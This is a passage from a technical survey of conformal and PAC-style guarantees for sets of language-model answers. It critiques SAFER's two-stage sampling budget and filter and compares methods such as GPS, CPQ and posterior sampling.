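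Developers also calibrate stopping rules within a single answer. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) studies when a system can cut short a reasoning model's long chain of intermediate steps. It deploys the rule that uses the fewest tokens among those that pass a risk test, and compares every learned rule with a certified fixed token budget, which plays the same role as First-K. A fixed budget is a sensible baseline for any adaptive rule because it is easy to certify, and a learned rule is worth the additional work only if it saves more tokens.

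## SAFER: a sampling budget followed by a filter

SAFER draws the same number of samples for every question and then removes the doubtful answers. It calibrates the sampling budget first and then the filter threshold, each with its own tolerance. This avoids the three-dimensional search of conformal language modeling, but the developer then has to combine two different kinds of guarantee.

### The smallest budget that passes

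For each calibration question, the developer draws up to M answers and notes the position of the first admissible one. A budget of s samples fails on a question if none of the first s answers is admissible. For each s, the number of failures gives a Clopper–Pearson bound on the failure rate, and SAFER takes the smallest s whose bound is at most α. If the bound exceeds α even at s = M, SAFER abstains on the whole task.

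Wang and colleagues prove the bound for one fixed budget, but the procedure picks its budget after seeing the data. The bound still holds because the samples are nested. The first eight answers to a question include the first seven, so a larger budget never has more failures than a smaller one. The developer can therefore test all M budgets without a correction, as with the scan over filter thresholds.

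With 1,000 calibration questions, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, a budget passes if it has at most 38 failures.

The SAFER paper's "abstention rate" is a miscoverage rate. Wang and colleagues count a question as an abstention when none of its M answers is admissible. In use, the system has no reference answer and can't recognise such a question, so it returns a set that contains no admissible answer. For Qwen2.5-7B on CoQA, a collection of conversational questions about a given passage, the rate falls from 37% with one sample to about 22.3% with 19, and levels off as the cap approaches 20.

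This floor limits the choice of α. With 1,000 calibration questions and δ = 0.05, the highest failure rate that passes is 22.7% at α = 0.25 and 21.7% at α = 0.24, where the procedure would usually abstain. That is presumably why the main CoQA experiments use a tolerance as loose as 0.25.

### Conformal risk control sets the filter

The filter can do harm only on questions that have an admissible answer within the sampling budget, so SAFER calibrates it on those questions alone. SAFER limits the probability that the filter removes every admissible answer to at most a second tolerance, β. It sets the filter's threshold using the method from *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022), which extends conformal prediction from miscoverage to other losses.

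Suppose a setting λ makes the output more cautious as it grows, and the loss on question i, Lᵢ(λ), never rises with λ and never exceeds B. The method picks the smallest λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on a new question is then at most α. The proof is short.

1. Imagine that the developer also knew the new question's losses and chose the smallest λ at which the average over all n + 1 questions is at most α. This ideal λ depends on the collection of questions but not on their order.
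2. By exchangeability, the new question is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. Its expected loss at the ideal λ is therefore the average, which is at most α.
3. The real rule replaces the unknown loss with its worst value, B, so it chooses a λ at least as cautious as the ideal one. Because losses never rise with λ, the expected loss is still at most α.

The method isn't overly cautious either, because the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n + 1) if the questions are i.i.d. and the losses are non-negative and rarely jump at the same λ. But the third step fails when a more cautious setting can increase the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct such losses for which the expected loss comes arbitrarily close to B, whatever α the developer chose. They fix this by replacing each loss with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee but makes the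 output needlessly cautious unless the original loss was nearly monotone.

In SAFER, the loss is 1 if the filter removes every admissible answer and 0 otherwise, so B = 1. The loss never rises as the threshold loosens. In the example with 38 failures among 1,000 calibration questions, 962 remain for the filter. If x of these lose all their admissible answers, the condition at β = 0.1 is (x + 1)/963 ≤ 0.1, so x can be at most 95.

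When the loss can only be 0 or 1, conformal risk control is the same as split conformal prediction, so the filter's true risk exceeds β for almost half of all calibration sets.

The choice of uncertainty score doesn't affect the average guarantee, but it affects how many wrong answers the filter can remove. Because SAFER's score is a sum over tokens, long answers tend to look more uncertain than short ones. Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, point out that this can make a correct answer look more uncertain than a wrong one. For example, a correct answer of 20 tokens with an average surprise of 0.2 scores 4, while a wrong answer of three tokens with an average of 1 scores 3, so the filter would drop the correct one first. Chen and Li average only the most surprising tenth of the tokens, which removes the explicit length factor. Trivia answers vary less in length than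 mathematical derivations, so the problem is probably milder for SAFER.

### What the experiments found

Wang and colleagues used 2,000 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA and 1,000 from ScienceQA, a collection of school science questions. They tested five open models: OpenChat-3.5, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They used half of each question set for calibration and half for testing, and set δ to 0.05. By default, an answer was admissible if its sentence similarity to the reference was at least 0.6.

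The average test error of the budget stage stayed below α for all five models. After filtering, the average error stayed below α + β − αβ in every reported setting. The same was true when answers were judged by word overlap, by mutual entailment (each answer has to imply the other) or by a language model. But many of those additional tests set α to 0.5, which is too loose to reveal much. On TriviaQA with word overlap, for instance, OpenChat had an error of 5.7% against a limit of 52.5%. One ScienceQA table for α = 0.05 prints the limits for α = 0.5, but its errors also stay below the correct limits, which start at 9.75%.

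On TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, the filter reduced the average set from 7.9 answers to 5.5 at β = 0.1. It also loosened the guarantee, raising the combined tolerance from 5% to 14.5%.

A developer who accepts 14.5% could also skip the filter and draw fewer samples. With 1,000 calibration questions and δ = 0.05, a budget passes at that tolerance with up to 126 failures, or 12.6%. Hu and colleagues measured a 4.9% failure rate for five unfiltered samples on TriviaQA, with the same model and a similarity cut-off of 0.6. If their measurements carry over, a budget of five or fewer would pass easily. The system would draw at most five samples instead of about eight, the user would receive no more than five answers, and the guarantee would hold with 95% confidence. The filter at β = 0.1 is hard to justify here. It could still be worthwhile with a better uncertainty score, or where the model needs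 many attempts to find a right answer but its wrong answers are easy to spot.

### Why TRON's budget was too small

Wang and colleagues compare SAFER with TRON, an earlier two-stage method from a team with the same lead author. In *Sample then Identify*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2024) designed TRON for models that answer questions about videos. TRON scores each answer by how often it recurs among the samples and needs no access to token probabilities.

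TRON also begins with a sampling budget, but sets it by ordinary conformal prediction. Each calibration question's score is the number of draws needed to get a correct answer, and the budget is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score. TRON requires every calibration question to have a correct answer among its samples. A second conformal step then sets the filter, and the combined error is meant to be at most α + β − αβ on average.

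The requirement causes little trouble with multiple-choice questions, where a few random guesses often include the right option. On Video-MME, a multiple-choice benchmark, four open models had errors between 17.7% and 18.1%, against a limit of 19%. The requirement fails for free text. In SAFER's comparison, which kept the test questions the model could not answer, TRON with OpenChat-3.5 had a test error above 6% on TriviaQA at α = 0.03.

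For example, suppose 31 of 1,000 calibration questions have no admissible answer within the sampling cap, and the developer leaves them out. TRON then sets its budget to the 941st smallest of the remaining 969 scores. Among all 1,000 questions, 59 have no admissible answer within that budget, so the failure rate is 5.9%, almost twice the tolerance.

This happens because calibration leaves out the 31 questions the model can't answer, not because the confidence parameter is missing. If the developer kept those questions and gave each an infinite score, the rule would take the 971st smallest of all 1,000 scores. Only 969 are finite, so the budget would be infinite and the procedure would abstain. This correction restores the average guarantee without a Clopper–Pearson bound. SAFER's improvement over TRON in this comparison therefore shows only that calibration must include the questions the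 model can't answer, not that a PAC guarantee is necessary.

### The joint claim

Wang and colleagues state a PAC guarantee for the two stages together:

Pr[ Pr(the returned set contains no admissible answer) ≤ α + β − αβ ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Wang and colleagues define the outer probability over the draw of the calibration set. Their conference slides repeat the claim that the limit on miscoverage holds "with probability at least 1 − δ".

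To check this, let R₁ be the true probability that the budget yields no admissible answer, and R₂ the true probability that the filter removes all admissible answers when there is at least one. The total risk is

R₁ + (1 − R₁)R₂ = 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂).

If R₁ ≤ α and R₂ ≤ β, the total is at most α + β − αβ, so the formula is right. The budget stage ensures R₁ ≤ α with probability at least 1 − δ. For the filter, however, the proof uses conformal risk control and shows only that the average of R₂ over calibration sets is at most β. The last step treats this bound on the average as a bound on R₂ for the developer's own calibration set, so the PAC claim doesn't follow.

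The claim is false for some sources of questions. Suppose the model always fails on 3% of questions and answers the rest correctly on the first draw, but with widely varying uncertainty scores. There are 1,000 calibration questions, with α = 0.05, β = 0.4 and δ = 0.05.

- The budget stage passes if at most 38 questions fail, which happens with probability 94%. It then chooses a budget of one, and R₁ is exactly 3%.
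- About 970 questions remain for the filter. The rule lets 387 of them lose their answer, so R₂ averages just under 40%, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points.
- The combined limit is 43%. With R₁ at 3%, the total risk exceeds it if R₂ is above 41.2%, which happens for about 21% of calibration sets that pass.

Overall, nearly one calibration set in five leads to a risk above the limit, when the guarantee allows one in twenty. The excess is usually a percentage point or two, which a user who treats 43% as a rough target would hardly notice, but it happens too often for the stated 95% confidence to hold.

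Using the same calibration questions for both stages causes another problem. Conformal risk control requires the new question to be exchangeable with the calibration questions that set the threshold, but SAFER selects those questions using a budget that depends on them and not on the new question. The budget is the first at which the failure count drops to the limit, so questions whose first admissible answer arrives at exactly that draw are somewhat over-represented. The effect is probably small with 1,000 questions, and its direction isn't obvious, but it breaks the proof even for the average guarantee on the filter.

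*Two-stage Risk Control with Application to Ranked Retrieval* (2024) is more careful about this. It tunes two successive stages on the same examples. It proves a finite-sample average guarantee for the first stage, but only an asymptotic one for the second, which becomes exact as the number of examples grows.

A weaker version of the joint claim holds if the developer uses separate questions to set the budget and the filter. With probability at least 1 − δ over the questions used to set the budget, the risk averaged over the questions used to set the filter is at most α + β − αβ. This guarantee still doesn't limit the risk of the particular filter that the developer deploys.

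### Three ways to repair it

If an average guarantee is enough, the developer can keep both rules and calibrate the filter on a fresh split. By Hulsman's formula for turning a PAC guarantee into an average one, the overall average error rate is at most b + δ − bδ, where b = α + β − αβ. This is roughly α + β + δ. For α = 0.05, β = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 18.8%. The true average will be much closer to b, which is 14.5%, because an unsafe budget typically exceeds its tolerance by a little rather than failing on every question.

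The developer can also remove δ by setting the budget with the corrected TRON rule, which gives questions without an admissible answer an infinite score. The guarantees for both stages then hold on average, and if the filter uses a fresh data split, the average overall error rate is at most α + β − αβ. Using a Clopper–Pearson bound in the first stage makes the procedure more conservative, but the final guarantee still holds only on average.

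Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, use separate data in this way for a chain of three language models, where a query moves to the next model if the current one's confidence is too low. They build the candidate settings on one part of the data, choose among them on another, and check each of the three models on its own separate part. They measure a stage's risk as the share of all queries that the stage accepts and answers wrongly, so the stage risks add up exactly to the total. If any stage fails its check, the system switches to a fallback that the developer specified in advance. The guarantee holds on average, and it requires five separate sets of questions.

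A PAC guarantee requires a confidence bound for the filter as well. The developer can give each stage half of δ, as with the two calibrations in conformal language modeling, even if both stages use the same questions. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (Calafiore, 2026) states this rule for any number of stages.

Reusing the data in SAFER takes more care than that rule suggests. The filter's certificate must hold for whichever budget the first stage picks, which a fresh split ensures. Without one, the developer could divide the filter's δ/2 equally among all M possible budgets. For M = 20 and δ = 0.05, each budget would get a level of 0.00125. On 962 questions at β = 0.1, this would lower the number of permitted losses from 95 to about 68, compared with 77 for a fresh set of the same size.

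The third repair is to test the loss the user cares about. The developer fixes the budget in advance or chooses it on a small pilot set. On the remaining questions, the loss is 1 whenever the final set contains no admissible answer, whether sampling or filtering caused the failure. The developer can then choose the threshold with a single scan from loose to strict at the full δ. Conformal language modeling likewise calibrates its stopping and rejection rules together.

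The table compares the rules for α = 0.05, β = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, with 1,000 questions for each test. In the two-stage rows, 962 of the questions reach the filter.

| Rule | Highest total failure rate that passes | What holds for the developer's calibration set |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER as published | 13.3% | A limit on the budget's risk, with 95% confidence |
| Confidence bounds at δ/2 for each stage | 11.3% | Limits on both stages and on the total, with 95% confidence |
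| One test of the total loss | 12.6% | A limit on the total, with 95% confidence |

Testing the total is less strict than testing the stages separately because it needs only one safety margin. It also uses the data more efficiently. If the developer uses 200 of 1,000 questions to choose the budget, the other 800 still allow 99 failures, a rate of 12.4%. *PASC* (2026), which calibrates pipelines of several language-processing steps, gives a related reason for using a joint score. The same examples are often easy at every stage, and dividing the tolerance among the stages ignores this.

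Separate certificates are better if the developer needs to know which stage is at fault, or wants to change the filter later without recalibrating the budget. For a user who sees only the final set, testing the total loss seems best.

*CARE* (2026), a safety layer for medical summaries, needs both kinds of calibration. It uses conformal risk control for hallucinations, where it has only one threshold to set. For omissions, it picks a setting from a two-dimensional grid, so it uses a fixed-sequence test from Learn Then Test. The two controllers therefore give different kinds of guarantee, and a developer who wanted a joint guarantee would face the same difficulty as SAFER.

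### How to test a PAC claim

SAFER's experiments appear to confirm the joint claim, because the average error is below α + β − αβ in every row. That comparison is the right test for a guarantee on average error. Angelopoulos and colleagues use it for conformal risk control, for example on a model that marks polyps in medical images. Over 1,000 random splits with a tolerance of 10%, the model missed an average of 9.87% of polyp pixels, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. If the results were roughly normal, about 45% of the splits were above 10%, which doesn't violate the guarantee because it covers only the average.

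A PAC claim concerns how often individual calibration sets lead to a risk above the limit, which an average doesn't show. In SAFER's main TriviaQA table, the combined limit at β = 0.4 is 0.43, and OpenChat's error is 0.4225 ± 0.0214. The table doesn't label the ± value, but it is most likely the standard deviation over random splits, since later tables in the paper give "Mean ± Std". The value is also close to the standard deviation of about 0.022 that the calibration and test draws should together produce with about 1,000 questions on each side of the split. Wang and colleagues don't state how many splits they used.

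On this reading, the average is only about a third of a standard deviation below the limit. If the errors are roughly normal, 36% of the splits had a measured error above 0.43.

The true risk probably exceeded 0.43 in fewer than 36% of cases, because each measured error includes noise from a finite test set. A system with a true risk of exactly 42% would show an error above 43% on about a quarter of test sets of 1,000 questions. This noise has a standard deviation of √(0.4225 × 0.5775/1,000), or about 0.0156. Subtracting its variance from the total variance leaves a standard deviation of about 0.0146 for the true risk. The 0.43 limit is then half a standard deviation above the average, so about 30% of calibration draws would have a true risk above it.

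The table repeats this calculation for OpenChat on TriviaQA with α = 0.05. The last two columns are rough estimates based on the normal approximation.

| β | Combined limit | Error, mean ± standard deviation | Splits with measured error above the limit | Calibration draws with true risk above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9.75% | 8.90% ± 1.28 | 25% | 18% |
| 0.10 | 14.5% | 13.75% ± 1.55 | 31% | 25% |
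| 0.20 | 24.0% | 23.18% ± 1.85 | 33% | 26% |
| 0.40 | 43.0% | 42.25% ± 2.14 | 36% | 30% |

If a PAC guarantee with δ = 0.05 held, the values in the last column would be at most 5%. The estimates are crude, but they are far enough above 5% to suggest that the joint claim fails in SAFER's own experiments as well as in the constructed example.

The normal approximation is less suitable for the tests on GPT-4o-mini, which used answer frequency as the score. With a limit of 51.25%, the error was 46.9% with a standard deviation of 8.5 points. Frequencies among a handful of samples take few distinct values, so a small change in the calibration set can change the threshold sharply. The error was 22.9% at each of the four strictest limits, apparently because the filter removed no answers that mattered, but both the error and its spread rose sharply at looser limits. With results this uneven, an average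 is even less informative about individual calibration sets.

A better report would give the share of calibration draws whose risk exceeds the limit and compare it with δ. Farzaneh and Simeone report this share for a tolerance of 0.2 and δ = 0.2. Over 100 random splits, ordinary tuning chose a setting whose risk exceeded the tolerance in 53% of cases, and Learn Then Test did so in 3%. With 100 independent trials, a 5% share would have a standard error of about two percentage points, so it would be easy to distinguish from 20%. However, splits of one pool overlap and aren't independent, so the result describes that pool better than it describes all possible questions.

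The count should include draws on which the procedure abstained as successes, because they are successes under the PAC guarantee. The report should also give the share of such draws separately, because otherwise a procedure that nearly always abstains would look excellent.

Test noise usually inflates the share of splits above the limit. *GoCo* (2026), on releasing predicted descriptions of gene function, shows how this share can still be used. Suppose the developer splits a fixed pool into a calibration part and a test part, and deploys a setting only if its average loss on the calibration part is within the tolerance. The average loss over the whole pool can then exceed the tolerance only if the average on the test part does. The share of splits with excessive test error is therefore an upper bound on the share with excessive risk for the pool. If it is below δ, the claim has passed a demanding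 test on that pool, but if it is above δ, the developer has to estimate how much of the excess comes from test noise.

A larger test set reduces that noise, and a smaller calibration set makes real violations easier to see. With 200 questions for calibration and 1,800 for testing, the calibration draw would contribute a standard deviation of about 3.4 points at β = 0.4, and the test draw only 1.2. Wang and colleagues already ran SAFER on TriviaQA with a tenth of the data for calibration, so they could count the violations there without drawing new samples.

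## Answer sets with guarantees on average

A developer who accepts an average guarantee needn't choose δ, and a single conformal step can calibrate the whole procedure. In *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) draw a fixed number of answers per question, score each for reliability and keep those above a threshold set by conformal risk control. The loss is 1 whenever the final set contains no admissible answer, whether sampling or filtering caused the failure, so the difficulty with SAFER's joint claim doesn't arise. They call the procedure "learn-then-test", but it involves no hypothesis tests and its guarantee holds on average. *Conf-Gen* (2026) extends conformal risk control to generative models more generally, including image generators.

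If the unfiltered samples fail on too many calibration questions, no threshold can meet the tolerance α. Li, Hu and colleagues give the lowest feasible tolerance as x/(n + 1), where x is the number of these failures among n calibration questions. This is slightly too low, because their rule for choosing the threshold requires (x + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α. With 50 failures among 500 questions, their formula gives 50/501, or 9.98%, but no threshold passes at α = 10% because 51/501 is 10.2%.

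This feasibility check also shows a weakness of average guarantees. Suppose α is 0.1 but 12% of all questions have no admissible answer among the samples. About 7% of calibration sets with 500 questions would contain at most 49 such failures and pass the check. For these sets, the true risk is at least 12%, since filtering cannot fix the failures. The average risk stays under 10% only because the procedure abstains for the other 93% of calibration sets, and abstention counts as no risk. If the failure rate were barely above 10%, nearly half of the calibration sets would pass, whereas at most 5% could pass under a PAC guarantee with δ = 0.05.

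An average guarantee is therefore a poor fit for a procedure that either answers every question or abstains on the whole task. The guarantee is more useful when the procedure can abstain on individual questions.

### A predicted budget for each question

Generative Prediction Sets (GPS), the method of Shahrokhi and colleagues, reduces predicting text to predicting how many samples a question needs before an admissible answer appears. A single upper limit on that number then describes the whole prediction set.

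1. For each calibration question, draw up to M answers and record the position K of the first admissible one. If there is none, set K = M + 1.
2. On separate questions, train a model f that predicts K from features of the question.
3. For each calibration question, compute the shortfall K − f(x). Sort the shortfalls and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Call it τ.
4. For a new question, compute B = f(x) + τ, rounded down. If B exceeds M, abstain on this question. Otherwise draw B answers and return them.

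Suppose M = 25, α = 0.1, and the 90th smallest shortfall among 99 calibration questions is 4.3. A new question with a prediction of 2.1 gets six samples, and one with a prediction of 12.5 gets 16. For a prediction of 23, B would be 27, so the system abstains.

The quality of the predictor determines how large τ has to be. A calibration question with no admissible answer has K = 26, so a prediction of 24 falls short by only 2, while a prediction of 3 falls short by 23. A predictor that gives high values to such questions therefore keeps τ small, which lets the system give easy questions a small budget.

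### Why the guarantee carries over to the answers

The conformal step's guarantee about K is also a guarantee about the answers, because K is at most B exactly when the system abstains or returns an admissible answer.

- If B ≤ M, the system returns the first B answers. They include an admissible one exactly when its position K is at most B.
- If B > M, the system abstains. K is never larger than M + 1, so K ≤ B is also true.

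By the usual rank argument, the new question's shortfall is at most τ with probability at least 1 − α. Since K is a whole number, rounding B down doesn't change whether K ≤ B. Therefore

Pr(the system abstains or returns an admissible answer) ≥ 1 − α.

This is also why a failure is recorded as M + 1. The developer doesn't need to know whether the true number of samples needed is 40 or 4,000, because any value above the cap has the same consequence.

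An abstention counts as a success under the guarantee. If the system abstains on a share a of questions, the error rate among those it answers can be as high as α/(1 − a). With a tolerance α of 20%, this limit is 20.8% at 4% abstentions, a negligible increase, but 40% at 50% abstentions.

GPS has two practical advantages over a stopping rule that inspects each answer. It fixes the budget before sampling begins, so the system can draw all the answers to a new question in parallel instead of iteratively, an advantage Shahrokhi and colleagues emphasise. Calibration also takes less work, because a judge can stop at the first admissible answer to each question. However, GPS needs extra questions with known answers to train the predictor.

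### The comparison on school mathematics

Shahrokhi and colleagues compared GPS with conformal language modeling on GSM8K, using GPT-4o-mini, a cap of 25 samples and 100 trials. The predictor's features were hidden states, the internal activations of a neural network as it processes the question. GPT-4o-mini doesn't expose its hidden states, so the predictor used those of Phi-2, a small open model. The table gives the abstention rates for this version of GPS and for the First-K variant of conformal language modeling.

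| Tolerance | First-K | GPS with hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 88% | 4% |
| 25% | 27% | 0% |
| 30% | 1% | 0% |

The percentages measure different things. First-K abstains on the whole task or not at all, so 88% means that it refused every question in 88 of the 100 trials. The 4% for GPS is the average share of questions it refused.

Shahrokhi and colleagues compared the two methods under the same PAC guarantee, at δ = 0.05. GPS normally has only an average guarantee, so they ran it at a lower level to match the older method. For a tolerance of 20% the level was 15.7%, slightly stricter than the 16.3% that the exact binomial calculation allows. Both columns therefore include the full effect of δ, and the gap is not due to a weaker guarantee for GPS.

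The gain comes from abstaining question by question, and it depends on good features. GPS with a much weaker feature abstained on 84% of questions at a tolerance of 20%, almost as often as First-K. If the feature carries no information, f(x) and therefore the budget are the same for every question. When too many calibration questions have failed, that budget is above the cap and GPS abstains on every question. At a tolerance of 25%, GPS with the weak feature abstained on 4% of questions, compared with 27% for First-K. Some of that difference may come from how many calibration questions each method had left for its final step.

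By a rough calculation, the task required little abstention. Assuming that First-K rejected no answers, its abstention rates are consistent with about 17% to 20% of the problems having no correct answer among the 25 samples. To bring the risk down to 15.7%, a system would have to refuse only 1% to 4% of the problems, as long as those were problems it would have failed. GPS with hidden states came close to that minimum, but First-K refused every problem because it could not refuse just a few.

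Dropping δ would also have reduced abstention, although this comparison didn't test it. If 18.5% of the problems are out of reach, a single budget for all questions should lead to abstention for about 86% of calibration sets of 330 questions under the PAC guarantee, and for about a quarter under an average guarantee. Good features reduced abstention more than that without giving up the confidence level.

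The abstention rates are the safest figures to take from this experiment. The appendix tables give average set sizes larger than the average number of samples drawn, which is impossible because the sets are made of those samples, so the two column headings appear to be swapped.

### Sampling only from answers that pass

A user who wants one answer rather than a set could use the posterior-sampling method of Emmenegger and colleagues. It returns either a complete answer or a refusal, and does not delete doubtful claims from a finished answer. The "posterior" is the model's distribution over answers, given that the answer's score passes a threshold.

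For each calibration question, the developer draws 20 answers. The refusal has a fixed starting weight of 0.1, and the answers share the other 0.9 equally. The threshold removes low-scoring answers, and the system picks from the remaining answers and the refusal in proportion to their weights. If all 20 answers pass, it refuses 10% of the time. If two pass, their combined weight is 0.09, so it refuses 53% of the time. If none passes, it always refuses. The refusal rate rises gradually on harder questions because fewer answers pass.

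The loss for a question is the probability that the system returns an answer with a false claim. A stricter threshold can increase this loss. For example, if two answers pass and the wrong one has a weight of 0.045 out of a total of 0.19, the loss is 24%. If a slightly stricter threshold removes the correct answer, the total falls to 0.145 and the loss rises to 31%. Emmenegger and colleagues therefore replace the loss at each threshold with the largest loss at that threshold or any stricter one, as is usual in conformal risk control. In their experiments, this added little unnecessary caution.

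Their guarantee averages over the calibration questions and their sampled answers, the new question and its samples, and the final pick from a finite batch. The phrase "almost surely" in one of their lemmas applies only to how, for a fixed question, the batch risk converges to the risk under the model's full distribution. It does not make the guarantee hold for the developer's own calibration set.

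The difference can matter when the batch is finite. Suppose only one answer in a thousand to some question passes the threshold, and it is wrong. The 20 calibration samples will almost certainly miss it, so the measured loss is zero. A system that samples from the full distribution would return it 0.9% of the time with a refusal weight of 0.1, but 9% of the time with a weight of 0.01. Emmenegger and colleagues tested this by letting the system try up to 50 times for each question and counting every unsuccessful search as a false answer. The results met the target with refusal weights of 0.1 and 0.2, but missed strict targets with very small weights. When the system instead refused after an unsuccessful search, as most developers would choose, the results met the target at every weight.

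The improvement in usefulness depends on how one values refusals. On mathematics problems, the method that deletes claims left many solutions incomplete once the target share of error-free answers reached 60%, and posterior sampling did better. On biographies, posterior sampling produced more complete and helpful text when it gave an answer, but the deletion method scored higher when refusals counted in the average. Another language model rated the responses and apparently scored heavily cut biographies above refusals. The biographies that posterior sampling produced were also slightly more likely to contain errors.

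### Estimating what the model has not yet produced

GPS predicts a budget from the question alone. Conformal prediction with a query oracle (CPQ), the method of Noorani and colleagues, decides during sampling whether another draw is worthwhile. A query oracle is a model that one can only draw samples from. CPQ never abstains outright, because it can add the label "everything else" to a set.

The stopping rule uses the missing mass, the total probability of all answers that have not appeared yet. After t draws, an answer with probability pⱼ is still unseen with probability (1 − pⱼ)ᵗ, so the expected missing mass is

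θ(t) = Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)ᵗ.

One more draw reduces this by Σⱼ pⱼ²(1 − pⱼ)ᵗ. The reduction shrinks with every draw, so the best way to divide a limited number of samples among many questions is to sample each question until the next draw would give a reduction below a threshold that is the same for all questions.

The probabilities are unknown, but the same sum can be estimated from the counts. The expected number of answers that appear exactly twice in t + 2 draws is (t + 2)(t + 1)/2 times that sum. If N₂ answers have appeared exactly twice so far, the next draw should reduce the missing mass by about 2N₂/t². With two such answers after ten draws, the estimated reduction is four percentage points, so another sample looks worthwhile. With one such answer after 30 draws, it is only 0.2 points.

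The published algorithm has the inequality the wrong way round for its negative estimate, so an implementation that follows it would stop when the expected reduction is large. The rule would also stop after the first draw unless the developer sets a minimum number of draws, because no answer can have appeared twice by then and the estimated reduction is zero.

Once sampling ends, CPQ gives each answer in the set a score of one minus its estimated probability. The label "everything else" gets two minus the estimated missing mass, so it enters a set last. Split conformal prediction then chooses one threshold for all scores.

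Noorani and colleagues prove that the stopping rule and the scores are each optimal, assuming that the model's answers follow the true distribution of correct answers. The coverage guarantee holds without this assumption, but the sets' usefulness depends on it. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times and never the correct one, CPQ estimates the missing mass as zero, and the calibration score is 2, the highest possible. If this happens on 12% of calibration questions and α is 0.1, the threshold has to be 2, and every set includes "everything else".

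The experiments compared CPQ with conformal language modeling and with the sequential filtering method of Kladny and colleagues, after adding the label to the latter two. The table gives the share of sets that needed the label on GSM8K, with answers from the model Mixtral-8x7B.

| Target coverage | Conformal language modeling | Sequential filtering | CPQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 74% | 56% | 48% |
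| 95% | 70% | 61% | 16% |
| 90% | 54% | 10% | 0% |
| 80% | 48% | 0% | 0% |

CPQ is clearly best at 95%, but its lead over sequential filtering is modest at 97% and gone at 80%. On a task about working out dates, with a target of 90%, CPQ needed the label for 72% of questions. Conformal language modeling needed it for only 63%, but reached only 84% coverage.

That shortfall was typical of conformal language modeling, whose average coverage was below the target in 13 of the 15 settings that Noorani and colleagues report, and by eight percentage points in three of them. A method with a PAC guarantee should usually exceed its target on average, because of the confidence margin, so the adapted version apparently didn't deliver the original guarantee, perhaps because of the added label. Excess caution from δ is therefore unlikely to explain how often it needed "everything else", and the figures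 are weak evidence of how the original method would perform.

### What holds for one calibration set

All of these methods come with average guarantees, but a developer can convert each of them into a PAC guarantee.

| Method | What the published guarantee averages over | How to get a PAC guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Hu and colleagues | Calibration questions, the new question and all samples | Run at a lower level |
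| GPS | Calibration questions, the new question and all samples | Run at a lower level, as in the GSM8K comparison |
| CPQ | The part of the calibration data that sets the score threshold, the new question and all samples | Run at a lower level |
| Posterior sampling | Calibration questions, the new question, all samples and the final pick | Use a confidence bound on the average loss |

Running at a lower level works when each question is either a success or a failure and the scores don't depend on the questions used to set the threshold, because the Beta law then applies. The second condition requires training GPS's predictor and tuning CPQ's stopping rule on questions not used to set the threshold.

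Converting an average guarantee to a PAC guarantee can make answer sets much less informative when the calibration set is small. In the GSM8K experiment, CPQ had at most 150 calibration problems. For a PAC guarantee with a tolerance of 5% and δ = 0.05, it would have to run at a level of 2%, or a target coverage of 98%. At a target of 97%, it already needed the "everything else" label for 48% of problems. The PAC guarantee would therefore probably have required the label for at least half of them, compared with 16% under the average guarantee.

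The developer tunes CPQ's stopping rule so that the average number of draws on the tuning questions stays within the sampling budget, but the average on new questions is not guaranteed to do so. If the budget is a hard limit, the developer should also cap the draws for each question and apply the same cap during calibration.

For posterior sampling, the loss on a question can be any fraction, such as 24%, so the Beta law doesn't apply. But after the replacement step, the loss never rises as the threshold gets stricter, and the system always refuses at the strictest threshold. The developer can therefore scan from strict to loose, as with risk-controlling prediction sets, and stop when an upper confidence bound on the average loss exceeds α. With the 450 calibration problems that Emmenegger and colleagues used for mathematics, Hoeffding's inequality would require a margin of 5.8 percentage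 points at δ = 0.05, and a betting-based bound would usually require less. The guarantee would apply only to a system that picks from a finite batch, however many calibration questions the developer has.

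## Accepting or rejecting single answers

Most of the guarantees so far count an abstention as a success, which suits a user who cares about all the questions asked. A user who sees only the answers given may care instead about how many of those are wrong. Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions, answers 200 of them and gets 40 of those wrong. It gave a wrong answer to 4% of all questions, but 20% of the answers it gave are wrong. To protect this user, the developer has to limit the selection-conditioned error rate, which is the share of wrong answers among those the filter accepts.

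The systems in this section give one answer per question, and most draw further samples only to measure uncertainty. The filter accepts the answer if its uncertainty is at most a threshold t; otherwise the system abstains.

### A ratio that can move either way

The selection-conditioned error rate at threshold t is

R(t) = Pr(accepted and wrong) / Pr(accepted).

A stricter filter lowers both the numerator and the denominator of this fraction, so the rate falls only if the removed answers are wrong more often than the ones that stay. *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) proves that the rate never rises as the filter tightens if the confidence score is perfectly calibrated, meaning that answers with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time, and likewise for every other score. Real scores are not perfectly calibrated. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence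 Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4's verdicts with human ones using two confidence scores, and agreement did not always rise with confidence under either score.

The ratio is not a problem when a single threshold is fixed in advance. If 500 calibration answers pass the filter, they are 500 independent draws from the distribution of accepted answers, and each is wrong with probability R(t). The Clopper–Pearson bound therefore applies with a sample size of 500. The bound holds for every possible number of accepted answers, so it also holds when that number is random.

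A strict threshold may accept too few calibration answers for a certificate, which requires at least 29 at α = 10% and δ = 0.05.

### COIN's search for the loosest threshold

In its practical instructions, *COIN* takes the loosest threshold whose Clopper–Pearson bound passes, but its formal definition also requires every stricter threshold to pass. The bound applies to a single threshold, so using it for either search requires a further argument.

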